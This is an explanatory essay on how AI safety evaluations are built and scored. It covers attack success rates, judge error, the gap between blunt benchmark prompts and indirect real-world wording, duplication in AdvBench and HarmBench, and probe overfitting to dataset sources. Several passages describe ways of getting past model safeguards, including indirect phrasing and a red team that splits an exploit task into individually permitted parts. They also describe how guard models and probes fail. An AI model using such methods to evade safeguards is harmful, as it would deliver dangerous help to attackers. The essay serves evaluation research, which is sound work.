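# Why AI safety evaluations favour their authors' own wording, and how far the results hold for other wording

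## What a safety score measures and what it is taken to show

A safety evaluation tests how a language model handles requests it should not fulfil, such as those for help with fraud, stalking or building weapons. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies the model. University groups run them to compare models or to show that a new defence works. The results often reach the public as a single sentence, such as "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests".

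A safety score is a count over a list of requests, often written by the testers or a benchmark's developers. It sounds like a prediction about what will happen when people ask the model for harmful things, but people who want to do harm may phrase their requests quite differently from those on the list. How the testers produced the count determines whether it holds for that phrasing.

### From a list of prompts to a percentage

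The testers start with a prompt set, the fixed list of inputs on which they compute the score. Many safety prompt sets consist of author-written prompts, meaning that the people who built the benchmark or the method under test wrote the prompts or had a language model generate them. The testers send every prompt to the model and collect the answers. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) defines in essence as

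attack success rate = (prompts that get a harmful answer, according to the judge) ÷ (all prompts in the set)

Testers use the attack success rate for plain requests as well as clever ones, despite its name. A refusal rate of 98% corresponds to an attack success rate of 2% only if every answer other than a refusal is harmful. Models often respond in ways that fall between the two, such as declining the request and offering general advice, so some companies now count safe answers instead of refusals.

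Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the share of test prompts, drawn from 16 policy areas and seven languages, for which the answer did not facilitate the requested harm. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 98.54% on the company's consumer site, where standing instructions about safety precede every conversation. It scored 96.34% without those instructions, on the programming interface for software developers. The attack success rate for the same model was therefore about two and a half times as high on the programming interface (3.66%) as on the consumer site (1.46%). Anthropic deliberately grades strictly. Some of Fable 5.1's answers about illegal drugs counted as failures because they contained procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use. Since a model that refused everything would score 100%, the company also reports how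 often each model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects (0.47% for Opus 5 on the consumer site).

Judges make mistakes, and small mistakes matter a great deal when harmful answers are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for a single try per prompt:

expected reported rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly marks) × (1 − true rate)

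If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful will report a rate of 3.8% on average, nearly double the true rate. The same paper describes two models that both have a true rate of 50%, but the judge reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Although the judge is 80% accurate on both, it overcounts harmful answers from the first model and undercounts them from the second.

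A safety score also depends on how many times each prompt is tried. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in a hundred tries will nearly always look safe in a single try, but it has a 98% chance of drawing at least one harmful answer in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, in which one method was allowed 392 answers per prompt and the other only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but we cannot tell from them which method is better. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight answers per prompt and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. That is reasonable, since a user can try again, but it yields higher compliance rates than a single try would.

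Many services supplement the model's own refusals with a guard model, a separate model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe. A guard model typically produces a score, and the system flags text that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. An activation probe is a small classifier that does a similar job using the protected model's internal states instead of its text.

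Karne set each guard's and each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real users' exchanges with ChatGPT, and then measured recall on 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Like a refusal rate, recall is a score on a particular set of prompts, so it depends on how the people who wrote those prompts worded them.

### One request in several wordings

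A fairly mild request, such as one for help reading a partner's private messages, can be worded bluntly, directly or indirectly. Blunt wording names the harmful aim, as a policy document would: "Help me spy on my girlfriend and read her private messages without her consent." Direct wording plainly states the act and nothing more: "How do I read my girlfriend's messages without her knowing?" Indirect wording leaves the aim implied: "My girlfriend is never off her phone these days. How would someone in my position get a look at her chats?"

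These levels follow the scale Karne uses. He counts versions as one request only if an answer that satisfies one also satisfies the others, with the same goal and level of detail. Human annotators checked a sample of his rewrites and confirmed that the intent stayed the same, though they had more trouble telling direct from blunt than telling indirect from the rest. The clearest break on the scale is between versions that state the aim and versions that imply it.

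A reader can judge how blunt a sentence is from the text alone, but whether its wording is natural or adversarial depends on where the sentence came from. Natural wording is what people use when they are not writing a test, whether or not they mean harm. Some of it is blunt, because an angry person may well type the first version above. Adversarial wording is chosen because it gets past a safeguard. It may look like nothing a person would ordinarily write, such as an encoded request or one followed by a string of odd characters, or it may look like an ordinary indirect question.

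So the same sentence can be natural or adversarial, depending on where it comes from. A jealous boyfriend who has never thought about safeguards may type the sentence about the phone, and how often users like him type it reflects how people talk. A tester may also try twenty phrasings and keep that one because it worked, and a high failure rate is expected on sentences selected this way. Dismissing a poor result on indirect wording as a "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training) that ordinary users would never think of would be a mistake, and so would reading a jailbreak's success rate as the rate at which ordinary users get harmful answers.

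Indirect wording can also be unnatural. A language model wrote Karne's softened versions under detailed instructions, and people with such aims may not write like that. Testers who want natural wording have to take it from real conversations. Held-out prompts, written by people who did not build the method and hidden from its builders until the test, are only a partial substitute because their writers still know they are writing a test.

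### The score as a weighted average

All of this fits into one formula. Sort the harmful requests by their wording, w. Let s(w) be the share of requests in wording w that the model handles safely, and let q(w) be the share of the prompt set that is in that wording. The score is then

S = Σ q(w) × s(w)

where the sum runs over all wordings and the weights q(w) add up to one. Nobody needs to choose the weights deliberately. A team that writes 200 prompts, 190 of them blunt, has given blunt wording a weight of 0.95 simply by writing them. Counting every prompt equally is itself an assumption, and it has consequences. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reweighted the prompts of four general benchmarks to allow for prompts on which models tend to fail together. Scores moved by as much as 10%, and models moved by up to 5 places in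 a field of 14.

A claim about deployment needs a different set of weights. Let p(w) be the share of users' harmful requests that arrive in wording w. The score that matters in use, and the difference between the two scores, are

S_use = Σ p(w) × s(w)

wording gap = S − S_use = Σ [q(w) − p(w)] × s(w)

The gap disappears if the authors' mix of wordings matches the users', or if the model does equally well in every wording. Karne's experiments give good evidence against equal performance. The main model in them answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. To illustrate the gap with invented figures, suppose a model safely handles 99% of blunt requests and 70% of indirect ones. It would score 98% on a set that is 97% blunt, but about 85% on users' requests if those were split evenly between the two wordings.

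The gap can also be negative, because authors who fill a prompt set with the hardest cases they can find will report a lower score than the model would get in use. Blunt prompts raise the reported score, and this effect is easier to overlook because the result looks good.

The formula keeps the requests fixed and varies only their wording. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the more general case, in which testers first specify the population of harmful requests they care about and the criterion for a harmful answer. The prompt set stands in for that population and the judge for that criterion, and either can be a poor substitute for reasons unrelated to wording. Among 160 supposedly harmful prompts in one well-known benchmark, they found questions about how to do well on adult dating apps and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the benchmark's ten prompts on political activities,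 they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that helpfully answers such questions gets a worse safety score. A reader should therefore check that the prompts ask for something harmful before estimating a wording gap.

### A rate, a ranking or a defence

People use safety scores to support claims that harmful requests will succeed at a certain rate in use, that one model is safer than another, or that a system will withstand a determined attacker. A test must meet different requirements to support each of these claims.

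Estimating how often a model fails in actual use requires a mix of prompts that matches what users send, and most prompt sets do not have that mix. OpenAI built the main benchmark in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about the test prompts for its voice model GPT-Live, which are spoken versions of text it generated from its own safety policies.

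To forecast the rate in use, the company relies on a method from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample past conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the violations. A random sample already reflects the users' mix, so nobody has to estimate p(w) separately. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the company later observed.

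OpenAI used this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. That rate covers all turns, nearly all of them innocent, whereas the 98% claim covers only harmful requests. A model can therefore have a very low violation rate per turn and a much higher one per harmful request. For example, if one turn in a thousand asked for harassing content and all the violations came from those turns, the forecast would mean that 8.6% of such requests succeed.

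A ranking seems to need weaker assumptions than a score, because a wording gap that is the same for both models cancels out. If model A does better than model B in every wording, it ranks higher whatever the mix of wordings, but if it leads only on blunt requests, the order depends on the mix. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that a single surface change to the prompts altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases, though it used general benchmarks rather than safety tests. The instructions given to the models can also reverse their order. In Anthropic's figures, Opus 5 beats Fable 5.1 by 96.34% to 94.67% without the consumer site's instructions, but loses by 98.54% to 99.53% with them.

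The way testers select prompts can also bias a comparison. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had generated to defeat its earlier models. As OpenAI acknowledges in the card, those earlier models were therefore expected to score lower. Prompts can also be too easy. OpenAI reported with GPT-5 that its standard set of disallowed requests no longer gave a useful signal because recent models handled it almost perfectly. Harder prompts do not necessarily solve this problem. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts could predict if a type of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Where the real rate had changed by at least half, those prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulated conversations.

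Resistance to a determined attacker depends on the wording with the lowest s(w), because the attacker looks for that wording and ignores the rest. An average over either the authors' or the users' mix of wordings doesn't measure it. OpenAI therefore gives its attackers a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a model would avoid unsafe help in all fifty of fifty attempts only 36% of the time, and real attackers do better than that because they learn from each refusal.

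Anthropic's card shows how such people work. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to obtain working software exploits from Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked the requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers made some progress by splitting the task into parts that Anthropic's policy allows individually, without telling the model the goal. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four needed help from a second, weaker model. A prompt set that states its objective in every line would not have tested this method.

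The GPT-5.6 card reports on all three claims for the same model: a forecast per 100,000 turns, a comparison with earlier models on hard prompts, and a worst-case result against attackers who adapt. None of these results can be calculated from the others. Many publications give a single percentage without making clear which claim it is meant to support. Readers then have to work out which of the three it can support from the prompt set, the judge and the number of tries, starting with who wrote the prompts and what they based them on.

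## How the making of a prompt set pushes it toward blunt wording

Most sets of harmful requests start as a list of things AI companies forbid, which the makers turn into sentences that other researchers download and reuse. Nearly all the decisions they make along the way are sensible, but most favour wording that names the harmful aim. The papers that introduce the prompt sets usually document these decisions but seldom measure how each one affected the wording, so the link between any one decision and blunt wording is mostly an inference.

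### Four widely used prompt sets

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt set called AdvBench to test an automated attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provided a common test so that developers of attacks and defences could compare results. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combined a prompt set with an automatic judge to correct inflated claims about jailbreaks. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) was built to measure which topics models refuse, with every topic given equal weight.

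| Prompt set | Makers | Where the items came from | What the makers selected or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou and colleagues | The authors wrote 50 harmful instructions as seeds, and an uncensored model expanded them to about 500 | The items are requests that most safety-trained models refuse when asked directly |
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4 condensed four companies' usage policies, and several authors wrote 510 items with that summary as a guide | They removed or altered requests that people might make for innocent reasons |
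| StrongREJECT | Souly and colleagues | 221 new items and 92 from seven earlier sources | They removed repeated, vague and unanswerable requests, and ones that models readily answered |
| SORRY-Bench | Xie and colleagues | 440 items, ten on each of 44 topics, from ten earlier datasets and new writing | They put every request in the form of a command |

The models these teams tested are long out of date, but the prompt sets are still in use. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main descendants. A paper can cite a prompt set without using it, but there are also more direct signs of use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints StrongREJECT's grading instructions, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls HarmBench especially valuable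 for repeated rounds of safety training.

Their methods are also typical of the field. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released up to December 2024. People wrote 70 of them by hand, and in most cases the same people wrote the accompanying paper. Another 26 came from templates, which are sentences with slots for a program to fill. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were written entirely by language models. Very few datasets contained natural conversations with a model. The review covers tests of social bias and moral values as well as harmful requests. Because 16 of the 26 templated datasets test for bias, templates are used less for harmful requests than the total suggests.

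### From a policy to a sentence

Some prompt sets are built from AI providers' usage policies, which name classes of conduct. Souly and colleagues compared the policies of five providers and kept six categories that all five forbid, among them non-violent crimes, violence, and disinformation and deception. Each category then needs about fifty sentences. The jealous boyfriend in the earlier example starts from a girlfriend who is always on her phone, whereas a benchmark author starts from the word "surveillance", and the quickest way to write a sentence that certainly belongs under that heading is to name the offence. The StrongREJECT and HarmBench papers document the use of policies. The effect on wording is an inference, but a plausible one, since phrases announcing a wish to avoid being caught recur in the finished sets.

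Prompts written from a policy need not be easy. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google in which a model expands a policy into a three-level tree of topics. Another model looks for published documents on each topic and extracts details such as the countries and social groups involved. A template then combines the topic, the details and the intended use into a test query. On medical advice and self-harm, these queries drew failure rates up to five times as high as human-written sets did, and queries that used the third level of topics drew more failures than those that stopped at the second. Supplying some of the missing circumstances seems to make prompts harder. But the team set out to find failures, and it counted any medical advice without a disclaimer as one. The result is good evidence that the queries were harder, but not that people talk that way.

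People who write seed examples have used language models, so they have expectations about which sentences a model will refuse. Experimental psychologists have the same problem when they choose words for their experiments. *The Potential for Experimenter Bias Effects in Word Recognition Experiments* (Forster, 2000) showed that researchers could predict better than chance which of two apparently matched words people would recognise faster, so a researcher can bias an experiment through word choice without meaning to. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) had already criticised psychologists for generalising from a few chosen words to the whole language. The same mistake is easy to make with safety scores, because a margin of error computed over 400 prompts from one team reflects the variation among that team's prompts but doesn't account for the possibility that everyone else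 words things differently.

### Multiplying the seeds

AdvBench began with fifty handwritten sentences. That was small for a benchmark, so a language model was shown five examples at a time and asked to write more. Language models tend to keep to the style of a list they continue, so although the full set has ten times as many items, it probably has much less than ten times the variety. All its harmful requests are commands, as Xie and colleagues note, and Souly and colleagues counted 24 among its 520 that ask for bomb-making instructions.

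Copying can also be indirect. Röttger and colleagues observe that a set of 200 harmful questions GPT-3.5 wrote for another research team resembles a set written by people. GPT-3.5 may have learned to write such questions partly from text in which researchers discuss them, although nobody has traced this.

To separate style from topic, Xie and colleagues deliberately rewrote every request in SORRY-Bench as a command, which they call "one of the most common styles users would phrase their request". They then made 20 reworded versions of each request, 8,800 in all, with slang, misspellings, questions, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. This design is better than leaving the style to chance because it shows how the score changes with each rewording. But it covers only part of the problem, since a question can be as blunt as a command, and a misspelled or translated request still states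 its aim.

### Filters that favour the obvious

Once there are enough candidates, the makers throw some out. Mazeika and colleagues worried about "dual-intent" requests, which people may make for good or bad reasons. For example, encryption functions could serve security software or ransomware. No developer would want a model to refuse all such requests, so they do not belong in a test that counts every answer as a failure. The team went through the candidates several times, removing or altering them until hardly anyone could want the answer for an innocent purpose.

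Removing requests that leave the aim open discards the ones closest to indirect wording. Altering them may push the set further toward blunt wording, since the surest way to rule out an innocent reading is to state the harmful purpose. The paper documents both practices, but not how often an alteration spelled out the aim.

HarmBench also includes a hundred items that work against this pressure by supplying background text, such as a profile of the person a deceptive email is meant to persuade. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on these items than on the plain ones, but the two groups also ask for different things, so the difference cannot be attributed to wording alone.

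Souly and colleagues filtered on the models' behaviour. They sent candidate prompts from earlier datasets to nine models, searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal, and removed prompts that the models readily answered. All the prompts they finally selected were ones that the latest models from the major providers refused. The effect on the mix of wordings follows from the weights introduced earlier. If q(w) is the share of candidates in wording w, and r(w) is the share of those candidates that pass the filter, the new share is

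q′(w) = q(w) × r(w) ÷ Σ q(v) × r(v)

where the sum runs over all wordings v. Suppose that half the candidates are blunt and half indirect, and that 90% of the blunt ones and 30% of the indirect ones pass. These figures are invented, but with them the finished set is 75% blunt, although nobody has preferred a blunt prompt to an indirect one.

The filter made sense for its purpose, because measuring how much a jailbreak adds requires requests that models refuse without it. But refusals of the plain prompts make a misleading safety score, because the set contains only requests that models of that period already refused. Xie and colleagues collected published results for one version of GPT-4, which complied with 29% of requests in SORRY-Bench, 21% in HarmBench and 3% in StrongREJECT. They warn against comparing these figures directly, since the topics, settings and judges differ. Even so, one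 would expect a very low figure from a set filtered in this way.

The need to judge answers also pushes prompts toward blunt wording. In both HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the judge usually reads the request and the answer together and decides whether the answer provides what was requested. This is easy when the request states its goal, but much harder with the sentence about the girlfriend's chats, where a reply about phone settings might or might not be what the user wanted. Souly and colleagues therefore wanted detailed prompts with verifiable answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour. This documented requirement seems bound to favour explicit requests.

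HarmBench and StrongREJECT did this filtering in-house. Where a team asks outside annotators to label the items, disagreement probably has a similar effect, because annotators are more likely to disagree about an indirect request, and their disagreement is an obvious reason to remove it. Work by Rashid and colleagues hints at this. Their expert reviewers agreed at least 90% of the time about broad topics, but disagreed so much about the most specific ones that the team stopped labelling that level by hand and trained a model to generate it. The reviewers were judging topic names, so applying this result to prompts is a guess.

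### Tuning and reuse

A team that develops a defence will run the same prompts many times and keep the changes that improve the score. To guard against this, Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 HarmBench items for development and 410 for the final test, and forbade tuning on the test items or on requests with the same meaning. Zou and colleagues likewise developed their attack on 25 requests and tested it on others.

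Splitting a prompt set in this way shows whether a method has merely learned particular items, but not whether it has learned a way of writing, because the same people or the same model wrote both halves. Research on language datasets suggests that this is a real risk. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined datasets in which paid workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. In one dataset, a simple classifier that saw only the workers' sentence chose the right one of the three labels about 67% of the time, because workers had habits such as using negation to write a contradiction. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found that models often did worse on examples from workers who had not contributed to the training data. A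 filter for harmful requests could likewise learn a benchmark author's habits.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist one particular attack, and the results show a related effect. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant models. The training helped less against attacks that differed from that one, including two in which another language model writes the prompts. The defence worked best on the kind of text it was trained on, though the experiment varied the type of attack and not the bluntness of the request.

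Researchers then reuse the prompts in later papers, and they have a strong reason to. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work on automated attacks. Changing only the permitted length of the model's answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so comparing figures from different papers was close to meaningless. A shared prompt set with fixed settings makes the results comparable. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before.

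Benchmarks borrow prompts from one another, and the wording carries over. HarmBench's 200 standard requests are modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition. StrongREJECT contains 25 AdvBench prompts, and SORRY-Bench draws on all three of these benchmarks. The borrowing is seldom word for word (only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 items are identical to earlier ones), but a similar style can survive substantial rewriting. When a model does well on several of these benchmarks, a reader should not count the results as independent confirmations.

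### What blunt prompts are good for

There is a strong case for blunt, author-written prompts. If a model helps with a request that openly states a criminal purpose, the failure can't be blamed on a misunderstanding. Either the model has not learned the policy or it does not apply it. Blunt prompts are the cleanest test of this, so developers should include them. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the policy or may have learned to react to alarming words.

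Clear labels matter just as much, and makers who insist on unmistakably harmful prompts are correcting a real fault in existing sets. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about dating apps among supposedly harmful prompts, and Souly and colleagues give further examples from older sets. One prompt asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another asks about edible cannabis, which is legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed.

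Prompt sets are also worded literally for a technical reason, which their users tend to overlook. HarmBench distinguishes a "behaviour", the harmful thing a model might do, from the "test cases" that try to bring it about. An attack method takes the behaviour as input and can word its test cases in any way, and the judge then compares the model's answer with the behaviour. The behaviour is a specification, so it should be as literal as possible. Sending it to the model word for word is only one of the 18 methods that Mazeika and colleagues compared. Much of the bluntness in published tests comes from using specifications as if they were users' messages.

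Invented requests are also easier to share than real conversations, which contain private information, and anyone can rerun the same list later. Souly and colleagues chose prompts whose answers would not reveal dangerous or obscure information, so that researchers could publish the models' responses. Authors can also cover harms that would rarely appear in a sample of ordinary use, as OpenAI forecasts for harassment. Xie and colleagues found that requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud in ten existing datasets, and they wrote new items to fill such gaps.

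A team that resists these pressures gets results that are harder to interpret. For *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Kazakh wrote 5,717 short prompts in the style of children and teenagers. The writers could take suggestions from language models, but they rejected drafts that sounded formal or templated and rewrote them from scratch. The prompts do sound like young people's questions, and many are harmless, such as how to stop shaking before an exam. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* takes this as a sign of safety gaps, but the other 71.8% can't all be counted as failures, because a good assistant should answer many of these questions. A useful score would need a judge to decide what a good answer to each prompt looks like.

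### A drunk-driving test that rewarded reassurance

Direct questions can also measure the wrong thing. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) look for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data would not expect. One of the eight behaviours is encouraging people to drink and drive. They train a small model on the data, send it 80 prompts, and have a second model grade the answers from 0 to 1.

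In an earlier version of this test, the user asked for permission to drive after drinking. The team found that a model could score highly by reassuring the user about anything. Training that had only made a model more agreeable would therefore have looked like training that made it favour drunk driving.

In the new version, 48 of the 80 prompts never mention drinking and driving. They ask for everyday advice, such as how to make a drive more pleasant, relax at the end of a working day or organise an evening out. On these prompts, a merely helpful answer scores zero, because the model shows the behaviour only if it raises the subject itself. Twenty other prompts still ask directly or attempt a jailbreak. The team built its self-harm test on the same principle, and 56 of its 80 prompts express ordinary distress without mentioning self-harm. Before the special training, the small model scored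 0.10 on the new drunk-driving test and below 0.06 on each of the other seven tests, so the team counts only scores that clearly exceed these starting levels.

The direct questions here made models look worse than they were, which is the opposite of the usual wording gap, but the cause is similar. When a question states the whole aim, the model can do little except agree or decline, and it may do either for reasons unrelated to the harm. In a refusal test, for example, it may decline because the words are alarming. The redesign does not directly solve that problem, because it measures what a model volunteers rather than whether it helps somebody who asks.

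### Fixed questions in research on unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular material, such as private data or knowledge that could help in building weapons. Most researchers in the field rely on a few fixed lists of questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% used a "forget set" of questions the model should no longer be able to answer and a "retain set" of questions it should still get right. Five benchmarks accounted for nearly half of the evaluations.

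The papers that introduced these benchmarks warned about their limits. WMDP, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Its paper warns that using it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but several later papers did so.

Thaker and colleagues identify two ways in which lists of test questions encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test. Some methods screen or change the questions, and without held-out questions, their developers have to look at the test to build them. Some benchmarks also define the material to be forgotten only through the test questions, so developers have nothing else to work from. Thaker and colleagues then made small changes to the questions, without trying to trick the model, and found that supposedly forgotten information was still accessible.

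Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, measured the effect of paraphrasing test questions. They had several language models write 15 versions of each question, and also tried putting unrelated questions and answers before it. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the tested model failed every time. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the measured share of surviving knowledge by up to 43% in models after unlearning.

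Part of that rise comes from the scoring rule, which gives a model many chances at each question and requires only one right answer. For the same reason, the score of the original model, which had not unlearned anything, also rose by 31%. Subtracting one rise from the other would not isolate the effect of wording, because the original model knew more to begin with and had less room to improve. The basic finding is more reliable than the size of the rise. The questions were not yes-or-no, so lucky guesses should be rare, and a model that answers a paraphrase correctly has probably not lost the fact.

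Unlearning questions are not blunt like harmful requests, so this case is evidence about tuning and reuse rather than about prompts that name harmful aims. It also shows how easily researchers return to testing on their own wording. The unlearning method that Singh and colleagues proposed left no measurable knowledge behind on the stricter test, but the same team had produced both the dataset and the paraphrases.

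## Checking a prompt set for repeated, recognisable and published wording

Before trusting a score, a reader can check the wording of the prompt set for traces of its makers' decisions. Finding repeated wording requires only the prompts. Testing whether a classifier can recognise where a prompt came from also requires other datasets for comparison, and looking for effects of publication requires access to the model or its training data.

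### Repeated wording

The quickest check is to count words and short phrases. Golchin and Wetter pooled AdvBench with HarmBench's 200 standard requests, dropped common words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "create", and picked out the 40 most frequent single words, pairs and triples. Many of the phrases name a crime, such as "commit identity theft". Others reveal the user's harmful intent through words that are harmless individually, such as "without getting caught".

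A list like this takes minutes to make and gives a good idea of how the authors write. It can't show that the phrases are unrealistic, because that depends on how often people with harmful aims use them. Golchin and Wetter say that even unskilled offenders rarely use them, but their word counts don't include any messages from users.

Counting words also misses requests that repeat one another in slightly different terms. To find these, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model that turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two prompts with vectors a and b is then

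similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The tester chooses a threshold, compares every prompt with every other, and calls a prompt unique if no other prompt reaches the threshold. Nobody has established which threshold marks a duplicate, so Golchin and Wetter tried values from 0.7 to 0.99. They also ran the procedure on random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

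| Set | Prompts | Share unique at a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | about 11% |
| GSM8K sample | 520 | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | 84% |
| GSM8K sample | 200 | 96.5% |

Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates at 0.9, which cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 but removed none from HarmBench.

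The maths problems are only a rough yardstick. They are short stories about different people and quantities, while AdvBench's prompts are one-sentence commands that often open in the same way, so they would look more alike even if every request were different. But people who read the prompts also found them repetitive. Mazeika and colleagues combined automated and manual comparison and counted only 58 distinct harmful behaviours in AdvBench, though they had a motive to count strictly because they were presenting HarmBench as a better alternative. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), who had less of a stake, also found AdvBench repetitive in both its risks and its phrasing. Another made a similar complaint about BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions.

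The figures of 207 and 58 differ because the first counts sentences and the second counts requests. Several phrasings of one request are useful if they really differ, since they show whether wording matters. Near-copies add nothing except weight. If request g appears n_g times and the model handles a share s_g of those copies safely, then

score over all prompts − score with each request counted once = Cov(n_g, s_g) ÷ mean(n_g)

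The covariance on the right is positive when the model does best on the requests with the most copies. Suppose that 60 of 100 prompts are copies of one request, which the model always refuses, and that it refuses 30 of the other 40, which are all different. It scores 90%, but only 76% if each request counts once. If it never refused the copied request, it would score 30%, or 73% if each request counts once.

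Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication makes models look safer than they are, which is true only in the first of these cases. That case seems more likely, because authors tend to repeat notorious requests such as bomb-making, and developers train their models to refuse those. But the effect on current scores is probably small. Ten models had an average attack success rate of 3.86% on the 207 prompts that remained, so putting the duplicates back could raise the average share of safe responses by at most 3.86 percentage points.

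Duplicates do more damage to the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that the usual formula assumes independent questions, and that a group of perfectly correlated questions is worth only one. For groups of equal size m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, a standard approximation is

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

AdvBench has about nine prompts for each of the 58 behaviours. If ρ were 0.8, an invented but plausible value, the 520 prompts would carry as much information as 70 independent ones. The margin of error on a score of 96% would grow from 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points either way.

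A set can pass this check and still be blunt throughout. HarmBench passes at 0.9, although its makers' filtering favoured blunt wording.

### Recognisable wording

In 2011, the computer vision researchers Torralba and Efros trained a program to identify which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with three large modern image collections, and the program identified the right one 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that classifiers can also tell apart the large text datasets that developers use to train language models.

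If all the AdvBench prompts in a safety filter's training data are harmful and all the office emails are harmless, the filter can label both correctly by recognising the source, without learning anything about harm. It will then do well on any test drawn from the same sources.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for activation probes. The experiment used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones.

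Fomin's main measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Unlike recall, the AUC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

In ordinary cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Nearly every test prompt therefore has relatives from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes those relatives:

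1. Set one whole dataset aside.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Run it on the dataset set aside, and record its score for each prompt.
4. Do the same for every other dataset, then compute results for each dataset and for all of them together.

A probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, which means that the share of pairs it put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This drop did not appear on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets. The probe reached 0.997 on them because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data. For probes on three other models, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUC by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

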